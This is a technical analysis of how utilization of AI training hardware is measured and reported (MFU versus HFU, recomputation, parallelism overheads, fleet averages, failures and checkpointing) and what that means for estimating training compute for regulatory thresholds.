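If a paper mentions "activation checkpointing" without details, the run's HFU could therefore be anywhere from almost equal to its MFU to a third higher.

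### Counting operations with a profiler

Korthikanti and colleagues partly calculate their HFU figures by adding the expected repeated operations to the model's own and dividing the total by the measured time. This requires knowing exactly what the software repeats. A profiler should avoid that problem because it records what the chip does, but profiler measurements also contain errors.

In experiments for Epoch AI, Hobbhahn measured 13 image-classification networks on an Nvidia P100, an older data-centre GPU. Several software packages gave matching operation counts for the forward pass but couldn't count the backward pass. A method that combined PyTorch's profiler with Nvidia's Nsight Systems covered both, but it recorded zero FLOP for some operations in AlexNet and counted one VGG13 operation 16 times. A batch of 64 images should take 64 times as many operations as one image, but for some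 networks the profiler's counts didn't scale that way.

Hobbhahn removed the duplicates but couldn't restore the missing operations. After this correction, the backward pass took about twice as many operations as the forward pass, which supports the 2:4 split behind the 4/3 ratio. Most networks had utilizations between 30% and 75%, but two designs, MobileNet and EfficientNet, had utilizations of around 4% or lower. Hobbhahn suspected that the profiler had miscounted one of their layer types, but their utilization was also low when Hobbhahn calculated it from a different package's forward-pass counts, so they probably used the chip poorly.

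### Counting with the chip's own counters

Nvidia's Nsight Compute reads detailed hardware counters and can count the operations in each step, but it slows the job too much for routine monitoring. Pedersen and colleagues instead use two readings that are cheap to collect from any recent Nvidia data-centre GPU:

OFU = share of cycles in which the tensor cores are active × (actual clock / maximum clock)

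Pedersen and colleagues call the metric Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU), and Nvidia renamed it Tensor Flop Utilization (TFU) in a December 2026 post. The metric is closer to HFU than to MFU, because the tensor cores are just as active when they repeat a calculation or multiply padding. Nvidia nonetheless presents it as a substitute for MFU.

The chip reports tensor-core activity as an average over time, but it reports clock speed only at the moment of the reading. In a 50-minute test with one reading every 30 seconds, this mismatch added an error of at most about 0.2 percentage points.

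To test the metric, Pedersen and colleagues ran 500 matrix multiplications of random sizes for each combination of chip and number format and compared OFU with the utilization calculated from the known number of operations. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Chip and format | OFU | OFU corrected for padding |
|---|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 1.90 | 0.06 |
| H100, TF32 | 3.46 | 0.50 |
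| H100, FP8 | 1.58 | 0.07 |
| GB200, FP16 | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| GB200, TF32 | 2.10 | 1.03 |
| GB200, FP8 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| GB200, FP4 | 1.21 | 1.15 |

On the H100, padding explains nearly all of the error. On the GB200, the corrected metric is still about one point too low, possibly because taking readings 10,000 times per second slowed the counters.

Agreement was much weaker in real training. Across the 608 H100 jobs that exposed the errors in Megatron-LM's operation counts, the correlation between OFU and reported MFU was 0.53. Excluding the 82 jobs affected by those errors raised it to 0.78. (The paper's abstract gives 0.78 for all 608 jobs, but it applies only to the remaining 526.) At 0.78, one measure accounts for only about 60% of the variation in the other. Some of the remaining difference may be real, since jobs that recompute activations should have a higher OFU than MFU.

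The match was closer in the large pre-training project on 6,144 GB200s. Pedersen and colleagues averaged the readings within each of the project's 174 jobs and found a correlation of 0.98.

The counters can reveal recomputation, as they did in one smaller run. An 8-billion-parameter model for generating images and videos, trained on 256 GB200s, had a reported MFU of 26% and an OFU of 34%. Padding normally explains only one or two percentage points of the difference. Pedersen and colleagues found that the run used full recomputation, which the framework's formula had left out. Adding it raised the calculated figure to 33%. They call this a corrected MFU, but by the usual definitions it is the HFU, and the original 26% was the MFU.

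### Work required or work executed

"Compute used" can mean the operations the model required or the operations the chips executed. Policy documents mostly favour the first meaning. The Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving out recomputation because it saves memory without making the model more capable. The European Commission lists it among the compute that providers need not count. If a law uses compute as a proxy for capability, a model's total shouldn't depend on how much memory the developer's chips had.

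Counting required work also makes it easier to compare training systems. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that MFU is less sensitive to differences in recomputation than metrics based on chip counters.

Repeated operations use as much chip time and electricity as any others, which is a reason to count all executed work. An inspector could also check executed operations from the chips' counters without relying on the developer's description of the model. A 2025 study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre suggests using hardware-based estimates, which typically capture all computation, as a ceiling on counts from parameters and tokens. If the hardware total is much higher, the developer may have left something out of its count. But a hardware-based estimate includes recomputation only if its utilization figure does, so an estimate that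 uses MFU leaves it out.

Korthikanti and colleagues' tests of the 530-billion-parameter model show the difference between the two definitions. On 280 A100s, one training step took 49.05 seconds with full recomputation and 37.83 seconds with selective recomputation and sequence parallelism. Recomputation restores the same activations the chip discarded, so two complete runs would produce essentially the same model. If each lasted 500,000 steps, or 287 billion tokens, the totals would be:

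| | Full recomputation | Selective recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| A100-hours | 1.91 million | 1.47 million |
| MFU | 43.2% | 56.0% |
| HFU | 57.6% | 57.0% |
| Operations the model required | 9.3 × 10²³ | 9.3 × 10²³ |
| Operations the chips executed | 1.23 × 10²⁴ | 9.4 × 10²³ |

The executed totals differ by 31% for the same model, even though the selective run also repeats a small amount of work. A legal threshold of 10²⁴ executed operations would cover the first run and exempt the second, although the models would be equally capable. The required total is the better measure for such a threshold.

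The executed total better reflects the resources each run consumed, because the first run also used 30% more GPU-hours. But HFU alone would be misleading about efficiency, because it is slightly higher for the slower run. MFU correctly shows that the other run trained much faster.

The Commission's guidelines allow providers to leave out recomputation, but their hardware formula uses "GPU utilisation" without specifying MFU or HFU, which leaves some room for confusion. A provider that used HFU for a run with full recomputation would report a third more compute than the model required. The excess would be 25% of the reported figure. The guidelines allow an error of 30% of that figure, so the excess is within the margin but leaves little room for any other error.

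### When an HFU figure is read as MFU

If the goal is to estimate the operations a model required, multiplying peak compute by HFU gives a total that is too high by a factor of HFU/MFU.

| Run | HFU | MFU | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 billion parameters, full recomputation | 57.6% | 43.2% | 33% |
| Image and video model, full recomputation | 33% | 26% | 27% |
| PaLM | 57.8% | 46.2% | 25% |
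| 22 billion parameters, selective recomputation | 43.7% | 41.5% | 5% |
| 1 trillion parameters, selective recomputation | 57.0% | 56.3% | 1% |

An analyst might also make the opposite mistake, multiplying a run's utilization by 0.75 because it used full recomputation, without realizing that the developer had already excluded the repeated work. The estimate would then be 25% too low.

Recent papers often prevent both mistakes by stating what they count. The *Beam Model Technical Report* and *ThunderSync* both exclude recomputation from MFU. When a paper doesn't specify, an analyst can calculate MFU from the model's size and the tokens processed per second. If the reported utilization is about a third higher than the calculated MFU, it is probably HFU, even if the developer calls it MFU. The reported speed of the *Deep Ignorance* models was 38% above the speed calculated from parameters and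 tokens, which roughly fits this pattern.

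## What utilization large runs reach

Clock limits, padding and slow memory lower the utilization of every chip, even one working alone. When thousands of chips train a model together, they also have to exchange data and wait for one another. How much time they lose depends on how the developer divides the work, and most large runs combine several ways of dividing it.

### Exchanging gradients

In data parallelism, every chip (or group of chips) holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of each batch. The backward pass on each copy produces a gradient, a list with one number per parameter, used to adjust that parameter. The chips then average their gradients so that all copies make the same update.

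With the usual method of averaging gradients, each chip sends about twice the size of the gradient, however many chips take part. If a model has 8 billion parameters and each number in the gradient takes 2 bytes, each GPU sends about 32 GB per training step. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster with a network speed of 100 GB per second per GPU between racks, so the exchange would take 0.32 seconds. If each GPU processes 16,384 tokens per step at 400 TFLOP/s, computation takes about 2 seconds. The software can send the gradients of the last layers while the GPU is still computing those of earlier layers, so most of the exchange adds no time.

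If the developer uses eight times as many GPUs but keeps the total batch the same, each GPU processes only 2,048 tokens. That takes 0.25 seconds, but the exchange still takes 0.32 seconds. Even if the two overlap perfectly, the GPU has nothing to calculate for almost a quarter of the step. A larger batch would fix this, but beyond a certain size, increasing the batch does little to speed up learning.

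Large models don't fit on one chip, so developers often use fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP). Each chip stores a slice of the parameters and collects the rest from other chips just before it needs them. Fan and colleagues calculate that FSDP moves 1.5 times as much data as plain data parallelism if each chip processes its share of the batch all at once. If a chip splits its share into smaller microbatches, it has to collect the parameters again for each one.

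### Splitting layers across chips

Tensor parallelism divides each layer's matrices among several chips. The chips have to combine their partial results in every layer before they can continue, so this communication is hard to overlap with computation, and tensor parallelism is practical only over very fast links. In Fan and colleagues' cluster, each GPU has 900 GB per second of bandwidth within its 72-GPU rack, nine times its bandwidth between racks. Splitting also leaves each chip with smaller matrices, which its tensor cores process less efficiently.

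Small models lose the most utilization when a developer spreads them over too many chips. *GPT-SW3* (2023), a report on language models for the Nordic languages, gives a utilization of 15.7% for a model with 356 million parameters on 32 A100s, and 13.1% for one with 1.3 billion parameters on 128 A100s. The developers attributed these low figures to splitting the models too much. Their larger models reached utilization similar to Nvidia's.

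### Idle time in a pipeline

Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips, called a stage, a consecutive block of layers. The developer splits the batch into microbatches, which pass through the stages one after another. The later stages are idle at the start of a step until the first microbatch reaches them, and stages that finish early are idle at the end while others are still working.

Suppose there are p stages and m microbatches, and each stage takes time t for the forward and backward passes of one microbatch. Each stage works for m × t. Filling and emptying the pipeline adds (p − 1) × t, so the whole step lasts (m + p − 1) × t. The share of time each stage is idle is:

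(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

Chips in a pipeline with 16 stages and 64 microbatches are idle for 15/79 of the time, or 19%. If they would otherwise have reached 45% of their peak, this idle time lowers that to about 36%. Nvidia's 2021 Megatron-LM paper divides the idle time by the working time instead, which gives 15/64, or 23%, for the same pipeline.

| Stages | Microbatches | Idle share |
|---|---|---|
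| 16 | 32 | 32% |
| 16 | 64 | 19% |
| 16 | 256 | 5.5% |
| 4 | 64 | 4.5% |

The first two rows show another way adding chips can lower utilization. If a developer doubles the number of pipelines but keeps the total batch the same, each pipeline gets half as many microbatches, and its idle share rises from 19% to 32%. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's report on the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, calls large batches crucial for efficiency at scale because they reduce the overhead of both pipelining and data parallelism.

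Developers can also give each stage several smaller, separate blocks of layers instead of one large block. With v blocks per stage, the idle share falls to (p − 1) / (vm + p − 1). Four blocks per stage would reduce the 19% to 5.5%, but the stages would have to exchange data more often.

These formulas assume that all stages take the same amount of time and that sending data between them takes none. Fan and colleagues tested a four-stage pipeline with four blocks per stage and 16 microbatches on a shortened version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model. The formula gives an idle share of 4.5%. In practice, the first stage spent 29% of each step transferring data and waiting for other stages, mainly because the last stage had 20% more work than average.

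### Expert routing

In a mixture-of-experts model, some or all layers contain many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The experts are usually on different chips, so in each of these layers the data for each token has to travel to the chips with its chosen experts and back.

The router rarely spreads tokens evenly. If the busiest chip receives 30% more tokens than average, the other chips wait for it, and that part of the layer takes roughly 30% longer. The matrices are also smaller than in an ordinary model. The largest model Fan and colleagues tested has 512 experts and uses ten per token, so each expert processes only about 2% of the tokens on average.

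Other overhead depends on the total number of parameters, even though the useful arithmetic depends only on the active ones. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Allen Institute for AI rebuilt its training software for mixture-of-experts models. In early tests, adding experts slowed training, although the useful arithmetic per token hardly changed. The chips had to store, synchronize and update more parameters. The old software also copied routing information to the CPU, and the GPUs had to wait for it.

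Some remedies had problems of their own. Developers usually add a term to the training objective that penalizes uneven routing, but Tao and colleagues found that a router can learn to lower the penalty while the imbalance gets worse. They also found that running communication and calculation at the same time can slow the calculation by more than the overlap saves.

### Reported values

Some of the utilizations below are averages over whole runs, while others describe only a short test or a period of steady running.

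| Run | Chip | Number of chips | Number format | Utilization | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | V100 | – | 16-bit | 21.3% | MFU, from the PaLM paper |
| Gopher | TPU v3 | 4,096 | 16-bit | 32.5% | MFU, from the PaLM paper |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | A100 | 2,240 | 16-bit | 30.2% | MFU, from the PaLM paper |
| Megatron-LM, 39 billion parameters | A100 | 512 | 16-bit | 34.6% | MFU, recalculated from the step time |
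| MegaScale, 175 billion parameters | Nvidia Ampere | 12,288 | 16-bit | 55.2% | MFU in a system test |
| Llama 3.1 | H100 | 8,192–16,384 | BF16 | 38–43% | MFU in three configurations |
| *Deep Ignorance* | H100 | 128 | 16-bit | 41% | Calculated from tokens and GPU-hours |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, 3 billion parameters | GH200 | 160 | 16-bit peak assumed | 42% | Calculated from TFLOP/s per GPU |
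| Neurograf, five models | H100 | 4 and 8 | 16-bit peak assumed | 45% | Calculated from total FLOP and GPU-hours |
| Beam | B300 | 6,144 | BF16 peak | 21% | MFU in steady running |
| Beam | B300 | 6,144 | BF16 peak | 18% | MFU over all executed steps |
| Olmo-core, 1.2 trillion parameters | B300 | 512 | MXFP8 training, BF16 peak | 38% | Calculated from TFLOP/s per GPU |
| Nvidia's internal 2-trillion-parameter model | GB300 | 12,288 | MXFP8 training, BF16 peak | 42% | Calculated from median TFLOP/s per GPU |

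The first three values come from Google's comparison of earlier models with PaLM, which reached 46.2%. Gopher's result partly reflects recomputation, which *Scaling Language Models* identifies as a very large overhead in its training. Nvidia's Megatron-LM runs reach similar utilization when the count excludes recomputation. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* reports 34.2% for an 18-billion-parameter model on 256 A100s and 34.6% for a 39-billion-parameter model on 512.

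MegaScale, a training system that ByteDance described in 2024, reached 55.2% utilization in a test on 12,288 GPUs. It was 1.34 times as fast as Megatron-LM with the same model and number of GPUs, so Megatron-LM's utilization was about 41%. The difference came mostly from software.

*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites an MFU of 38% to 43% on H100s for Llama 3.1. Meta's report gives 43% on 8,192 GPUs, 41% on 16,384, and 38% on 16,384 with much longer sequences. These figures cover only the time when training was running, not interruptions.

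### Recent runs on Blackwell chips

Reflection's Beam had much lower utilization than the large dense models before it, at 21% in steady running, or about 470 TFLOP/s of useful work per GPU. Part of the gap probably comes from its design, because the chips have to store and synchronize a very large model for relatively little arithmetic. Slow restarts lowered the average to 18%. Getting back to 90% of normal speed typically took 34 minutes, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. In the next stage of training, with sequences of 32,000 tokens, the median MFU was 13.7%.

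Fan and colleagues measured 1,060 TFLOP/s per GPU, more than twice Beam's speed, while training an internal Nvidia model with 2 trillion parameters on 12,288 GB300 GPUs. The GB300 is the successor to the GB200. Its dense BF16 peak is 2,500 TFLOP/s, the same figure Hu used for the GB200, and its peak in 8-bit formats is twice that. The tests used MXFP8, an 8-bit format in which small blocks of numbers share a scaling factor. The measured speed is therefore 42% of the BF16 peak, or 21% of the 8-bit peak.

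This result is hard to compare with Beam's for at least three reasons. Nvidia's model uses 130 billion parameters per token, over five times as many as Beam, so its chips do more arithmetic for each token they exchange. The 8-bit format speeds up much of that arithmetic. Finally, the 1,060 TFLOP/s is the median over ten-step intervals in a test of new training software, while Beam's 18% covers every step of a three-week production run.

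Tao and colleagues reached 858 TFLOP/s per GPU with a 1.2-trillion-parameter model on 512 B300s, again in MXFP8. This is 38% of the 2,250 TFLOP/s BF16 peak and 19% of the 8-bit peak. They had to recompute activations in every layer to fit the model into memory. In a separate comparison, full recomputation reduced training speed by about a fifth.

Two small projects reached about the same utilization as Llama 3.1, using ordinary models and far fewer chips. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports 382 TFLOP/s per GPU for a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 80 GH200s and 415 for a 3-billion-parameter model on 160. The GH200 combines a CPU with a GPU of the H100's generation, whose 16-bit peak is 989 TFLOP/s, so utilization was 39% and 42%. *Neurograf v1* (Rotaru, 2026) describes five Romanian language models that together took 9.06 × 10²¹ FLOP and 5,682 H100-hours on one machine with four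 GPUs and another with eight. That is 443 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 45% utilization.

### Whole fleets

Utilization is much lower across all the jobs on a large company's clusters. When Nvidia engineers reviewed a group of the company's internal clusters, training MFU averaged about 20% over two weeks, according to Pedersen and colleagues, who say 35% to 50% is considered healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported MFU. Teams that measure their efficiency probably pay more attention to it, so the average across all workloads may have been lower.

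The 608 H100 jobs that Pedersen and colleagues studied averaged 25.1% utilization, with a standard deviation of 10.9 percentage points. A job at 40% would be well above average, but not extraordinary. This average gives an eight-GPU job the same weight as a 5,888-GPU job. Weighting by GPU count lowers it to 23.3%. To estimate the jobs' total compute, one would also need to account for how long each ran.

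A December 2026 post by Nvidia gives an even lower average of 17.2% for general language model training, from fleet measurements covering 54.8 million GPU-hours. The best-tuned runs reached 30% to 40%. These numbers are less certain than those in Pedersen and colleagues' paper because they come from the post's AI-generated summary. The summary also mentions inference and reinforcement learning jobs, so the 54.8 million GPU-hours may not all be language model training. The metric is Tensor Flop Utilization, which counts recomputation and padding, so the average MFU would be below 17.2%.

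Some jobs in a fleet are slow because of simple mistakes. One team training a robotics model on 256 H100s had left a debugging option on, which made the GPUs run extra checks through the CPU every time they exchanged data. The tensor cores sat idle for most of each step, and utilization rose 2.5-fold after the team removed the option. Pedersen and colleagues found the problem only because they were monitoring the chips' counters.

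### Does utilization fall with scale?

Utilization usually falls when a developer trains the same model with the same software on more chips. How much it falls depends on the software and on whether the batch size grows with the number of chips.

| Test | GPUs | Total batch | Speed per GPU compared with the smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's 2-trillion-parameter model | 4,096 to 12,288 | Grows with the GPUs | 98% |
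| Nvidia's 2-trillion-parameter model | 6,144 to 12,288 | Fixed | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8,192 to 16,384 | Fixed | 95% |
| Shortened DeepSeek-V4-Pro, new Nvidia software | 256 to 1,024 | Grows with the GPUs | 98% |
| Shortened DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Megatron-FSDP | 256 to 1,024 | Grows with the GPUs | 79% |

The last two rows show how much the software matters. Both tests used the same model on the same kind of GPU, and the time spent calculating changed by less than 2% in either test. With Megatron-FSDP, an existing Nvidia implementation of FSDP, the time GPUs spent waiting for parameters in the backward pass rose from 0.34 seconds per step on 256 GPUs to 1.26 on 1,024. Fan and colleagues found that on 512 GPUs this wait varied widely between steps, mostly because all the GPUs in a group had to wait for the last one to be ready. The new software requests parameters earlier and makes each calculation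 wait only for the parameters it needs.

Even a much larger increase in chips can reduce utilization only moderately. In a benchmark based on Llama 3.1 405B, Nvidia kept 85% scaling efficiency when it went from 512 to 5,120 Blackwell GPUs. At that efficiency, 40% utilization on the smaller cluster would correspond to 34% on the larger one.

Across different runs, there is no clear relationship between the number of chips and utilization. MegaScale reached 55% on 12,288 GPUs, Neurograf reached 45% on at most eight, and the small GPT-SW3 model on 128 reached only 13%. Nor is there a trend in the 608 Nvidia jobs, grouped here by size:

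| GPUs per job | Jobs | Average MFU |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 128 | 154 | 24.1% |
| 256 or 512 | 220 | 22.6% |
| 736 to 5,888 | 169 | 23.6% |

These averages exclude the 65 jobs on 288 GPUs, the group most affected by the error in Megatron-LM's operation count. The evidence is still weak, because the 608 jobs used only 80 configurations. The 49 jobs on 1,024 GPUs averaged 35.0%, while the nine jobs on 5,888 GPUs averaged 13.6%. Those nine differed by only about 0.1 percentage points, so they were probably repeated launches of the same run.

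One reason the trend disappears is that developers usually train larger models on larger clusters, and larger models have larger matrices and spend a smaller share of their time on inefficient steps. *Scaling Language Models* reports that attention took 39% of the accelerator time for a 417-million-parameter model but only 8% for Gopher. In Nvidia's 2021 tests, the trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100s reached an MFU of about 39%, compared with 34% for the 18-billion-parameter model on 256. Developers also have more reason to optimize a run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks.

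The number of chips alone therefore gives an analyst little reason to lower a utilization estimate. It is more informative alongside the batch size and model size, because a small model or batch is likely to run inefficiently on a very large cluster.

### Are published values typical?

Cloud companies that rent out GPUs often describe utilization of around 40% as normal. Lambda says large-scale language model training typically reaches 35% to 45%. CoreWeave's *Measuring MFU and job performance* puts well-tuned dense models near 40%, but cautions that this comes from developers' own published figures. Nvidia's fleet averages are about half as high.

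Selective reporting probably explains much of the difference. Many of the highest values come from papers that introduce faster training software, such as those on MegaScale and Nvidia's 2-trillion-parameter model. A developer whose run reached only 15% utilization has less reason to mention it, and many developers don't report any figure. Published figures also tend to describe steady running, after engineers have fixed the most obvious problems.

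Fleet averages tend to understate the utilization of large final runs because they include small experiments and badly configured jobs that nobody spent much time on. Nvidia's best-tuned runs, at 30% to 40%, are closer to the published values than to its fleet average. A large company's most expensive run probably gets more attention than most of the 608 jobs did.

Careful tuning doesn't guarantee 40%, though. Beam, its developer's main pre-training run, used 6,144 GPUs and reached only 21% after optimization. Assuming 40% would overstate its useful speed by a factor of 1.9 in steady running and 2.2 over all executed steps. CoreWeave's figure is for dense models, and many of the largest recent models are mixtures of experts.

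The usual 40% utilization figure also comes mostly from 16-bit runs. Nvidia's 2-trillion-parameter run matches that figure only when its speed is compared with the chip's 16-bit (BF16) peak. Applying 40% to the 8-bit peak would give almost twice the measured speed.

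## Failures, restarts and other lost time

Over weeks of training, machines break, software hangs and engineers stop the job to change it. Reserved accelerator-hours include this lost time, but most published MFU figures don't account for it.

### Goodput and effective training time

Goodput is the share of a run's elapsed time spent on training steps that the developer kept. MFU measures how fast the chips work during a step, and goodput measures how much of the time goes into steps that contribute to the final model. If the developer measured MFU only while steps were running:

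elapsed-time utilization = MFU × goodput

A run with an MFU of 40% and a goodput of 90% has an elapsed-time utilization of 36%, which is the figure to multiply by the accelerator-hours for the whole period. But some developers calculate MFU from the total training tokens and elapsed time. That MFU already reflects the lost time, so multiplying it by goodput would make the estimate 10% too low.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a goodput of 77.0% for the 21.9 days of pre-training of Reflection's Beam model. Beam's 18% average MFU covers only executed steps, so it has to be multiplied by goodput, which gives an elapsed-time utilization of 13.9%. Beam's token count implies a lower figure, 12%, possibly because the 18% is a simple average over steps. Slow steps last longer, so an average weighted by time would be lower. The 12% already covers the whole period, so multiplying it by 77%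 would wrongly reduce it to 9.5%.

The steady-state MFU of 21% would be the wrong figure to combine with Beam's goodput of 77.0%, because neither includes the effect of slow running after each restart. Reflection counts that slow running as lower MFU, not as lost time.

Developers use several names for similar measures. Meta reports "effective training time", the time spent on useful training divided by elapsed time. ByteDance calls its version the effective training time ratio (ETTR). *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) also uses ETTR, but includes time spent queuing for chips in elapsed time. A queued job uses no accelerator-hours, so this ratio would be too low to use with a count of allocated hours.

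"Goodput" can also include time spent on steps that were not kept. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) gives a goodput of 93% for Gemini 2.5 training. According to the model's report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the chips were computing for 93.4% of the time, but about 4.5% of the computed steps were replays or rollbacks. Kept steps therefore took up about 0.934 × 0.955, or 89%, of the time.

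### Why one failure stops the whole run

Most large runs are synchronous, which means that all chips combine their gradients at the end of each step before any of them starts the next. If one chip stops responding, the others can't continue. The usual communication software can't remove a chip from the group while the job is running, so the developer has to stop the job, replace the faulty machine, reconnect all the chips and reload the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the other data needed to resume training.

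More chips mean more frequent failures. If n servers fail independently, each at a rate of f failures per day, the average time between failures in days is:

M = 1 / (n × f)

Kokolis and colleagues tested this relationship on 11 months of data from two Meta research clusters, covering 4 million jobs and more than 150 million A100-hours. The larger cluster had 6.50 failures per thousand server-days, so a single eight-GPU server would fail about once every five months. A job on 2,048 such servers, or 16,384 GPUs, would fail every 1.8 hours, and one on 131,072 GPUs about every 14 minutes. Both job figures are projections, since the largest jobs in the data used about 4,000 GPUs.

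The study also gives a widely quoted average of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, which doesn't fit this pattern. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on handling interruptions, repeats the figure. The rate of 6.50 failures per thousand server-days implies about 29 hours for a job of that size. If the 7.9-hour figure were right, a 16,384-GPU job would fail every half hour.

The best-known record of interruptions in a single run comes from Meta's training of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of pre-training on up to 16,384 H100s, an average of one every 3.1 hours. Meta attributes about 78% of these to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Another 47 interruptions were planned, for maintenance or configuration changes. ByteDance's engineers later wrote that Meta's run had a hardware failure every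 2.78 hours, but that figure matches the average interval between all 466 interruptions, including the planned ones.

Meta has also published data for a later job on about 32,000 GPUs. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report 2.3 interruptions per thousand servers per day. The table converts each record to a common rate, assuming eight GPUs per server where the source counts servers.

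| Run or cluster | GPUs | Interruptions per day per 8,000 GPUs | Time between interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's larger research cluster | 16,384 (projected) | 6.5 | 1.8 hours |
| Llama 3.1, unexpected only | 16,384 | 3.8 | 3.1 hours |
| Meta's later job | about 32,000 | 2.3 | 2.6 hours |
| Beam, all recoveries | 6,144 | 6.6 | 4.7 hours |

Meta's later job used twice as many GPUs as the Llama 3.1 training run but ran almost as long between interruptions, because each server failed less often. The number of chips alone therefore predicts lost time poorly. Even within Meta's larger research cluster, the failure rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 per thousand server-days over about a year, depending on driver bugs, network faults and which problems the monitoring could detect.

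A few bad machines can cause a large share of the failures. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers the training of Solar Open, a Korean language model, on 63 servers with 504 B200 GPUs. Three servers accounted for more than half of operators' exclusions of machines from jobs. In a separate study, Kokolis and colleagues identified 40 servers that failed repeatedly, and removing them cut the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs from 14% to 4%.

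### The cost of saving, repeating and restarting

A checkpoint limits how much work a failure destroys, but saving one can also take time from training. Let s be the time training stops for each save, t the time between saves, M the average time between failures and R the time needed to restart. Three kinds of loss add up:

- **Saving** takes s out of every t, or s/t of the time.
- **Repeated work** averages t/2 per failure, because a failure comes on average halfway between two saves. That is t/(2M) of the time.
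- **Restarting** takes R per failure, or R/M of the time.

The total share of time lost is approximately:

loss ≈ s/t + t/(2M) + R/M

Saving less often reduces the first term and increases the second. Multiplying those two terms gives s/(2M), whatever the interval, and two numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting s/t equal to t/(2M) gives the best interval:

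t = √(2 × s × M)

This is a classic result by Young and Daly from research on supercomputers. At the best interval, the total loss is √(2s/M) + R/M. The approximation assumes that failures are random and don't tend to happen during saves, and that t and R are much shorter than M.

For Llama 3.1, M is 54 days divided by 419, or 11,135 seconds. Suppose each save stopped training for 10 seconds and each restart took 10 minutes. These times are assumptions, not Meta's figures.

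- √(2 × 10 × 11,135) = 472 seconds, or about 8 minutes between saves
- 10 / 472 = 2.1% of the time spent saving
- 472 / (2 × 11,135) = 2.1% spent repeating work
- 600 / 11,135 = 5.4% spent restarting

The total is 9.6%, consistent with Meta's reported effective training time of more than 90%. The 47 planned interruptions would add about 0.6% if each also took ten minutes, bringing the total above 10%, so Meta's saves or restarts were probably somewhat faster than assumed here.

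The loss rises slowly near the best interval and faster further away:

| Time between saves | Saving | Repeated work | Restarting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 8.3% | 0.5% | 5.4% | 14.3% |
| 8 minutes | 2.1% | 2.2% | 5.4% | 9.6% |
| 30 minutes | 0.6% | 8.1% | 5.4% | 14.0% |
| 60 minutes | 0.3% | 16.2% | 5.4% | 21.8% |

If the developer used four times as many chips with the same failure rate per chip, M would fall to 46 minutes. The minimum loss from saving and repeated work would double to 8.5%, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of M. The loss from restarts would quadruple to 22%, even if each restart still took ten minutes.

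Developers have already found ways to save with very little lost time. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, a system that copies the model's state to ordinary server memory and to other machines while training continues. In tests on 2,048 to 16,384 GPUs, each save stopped training for at most 0.04 seconds, compared with about 7 to 13 seconds for the standard method in Megatron-LM. Saving after every step reduced MFU by less than 0.9%. With saves that frequent, a failure means repeating about one step of work, and nearly all the remaining lost time comes from finding the fault and restarting.

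Restarts are harder to shorten, and some of their steps take longer on larger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues found that setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. A full restart on 98,000 GPUs took up to ten minutes. They estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes, which would leave eight minutes of training between restarts, or 44% of the time.

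The estimate of 18 minutes between failures looks pessimistic compared with the paper's own data. At the per-GPU failure rate of its 32,000-GPU job, a 100,000-GPU job would fail about every 50 minutes, and ten-minute restarts would take 20% of the time instead of 56%. A new cluster of that size could well be less reliable than one already debugged, but the 44% of time left for training shouldn't be taken as typical of 100,000-GPU runs.

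Another approach keeps most of the chips working during a repair. Salpekar and colleagues divide the job into replicas of several thousand GPUs each, and when one replica fails, the others continue without it. In their test on 98,000 GPUs, recovery stalled training for three minutes instead of ten, which they calculate would raise effective training time from 44% to 80%. Google used a similar method for Gemini 2.5. When hardware failed, training paused for tens of seconds and then continued at about 97% of normal speed while the affected group of chips recovered. The run had several failures per hour, and each would otherwise have stopped training for ten minutes or more.

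### What large runs have lost

Published records range from 77% to 97%, but they don't all measure the same thing.

| Run | Chips | Reported share of time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra (2023) | TPU v4 | 97% | Goodput |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | up to 16,384 H100s | more than 90% | Useful training time |
| ByteDance, dense model (2025) | 9,600 Nvidia Hopper GPUs | up to 97% | Productive training time |
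| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | several pods of 8,960 TPU v5p | 93.4% | Time spent computing |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | several pods of 8,960 TPU v5p | 89% | Kept steps, calculated from Google's figures |
| Meta's later job (2026) | about 32,000 GPUs | 95–97% | Effective training time |
| Beam (2026) | 6,144 GB300s | 77.0% | Kept steps |

According to *Gemini* (2023), goodput for the largest Gemini training job rose from 85% to 97% after Google began keeping extra copies of the model's state in memory. When a failure occurred, the chips could restore the model from one of those copies instead of reading a checkpoint from storage.

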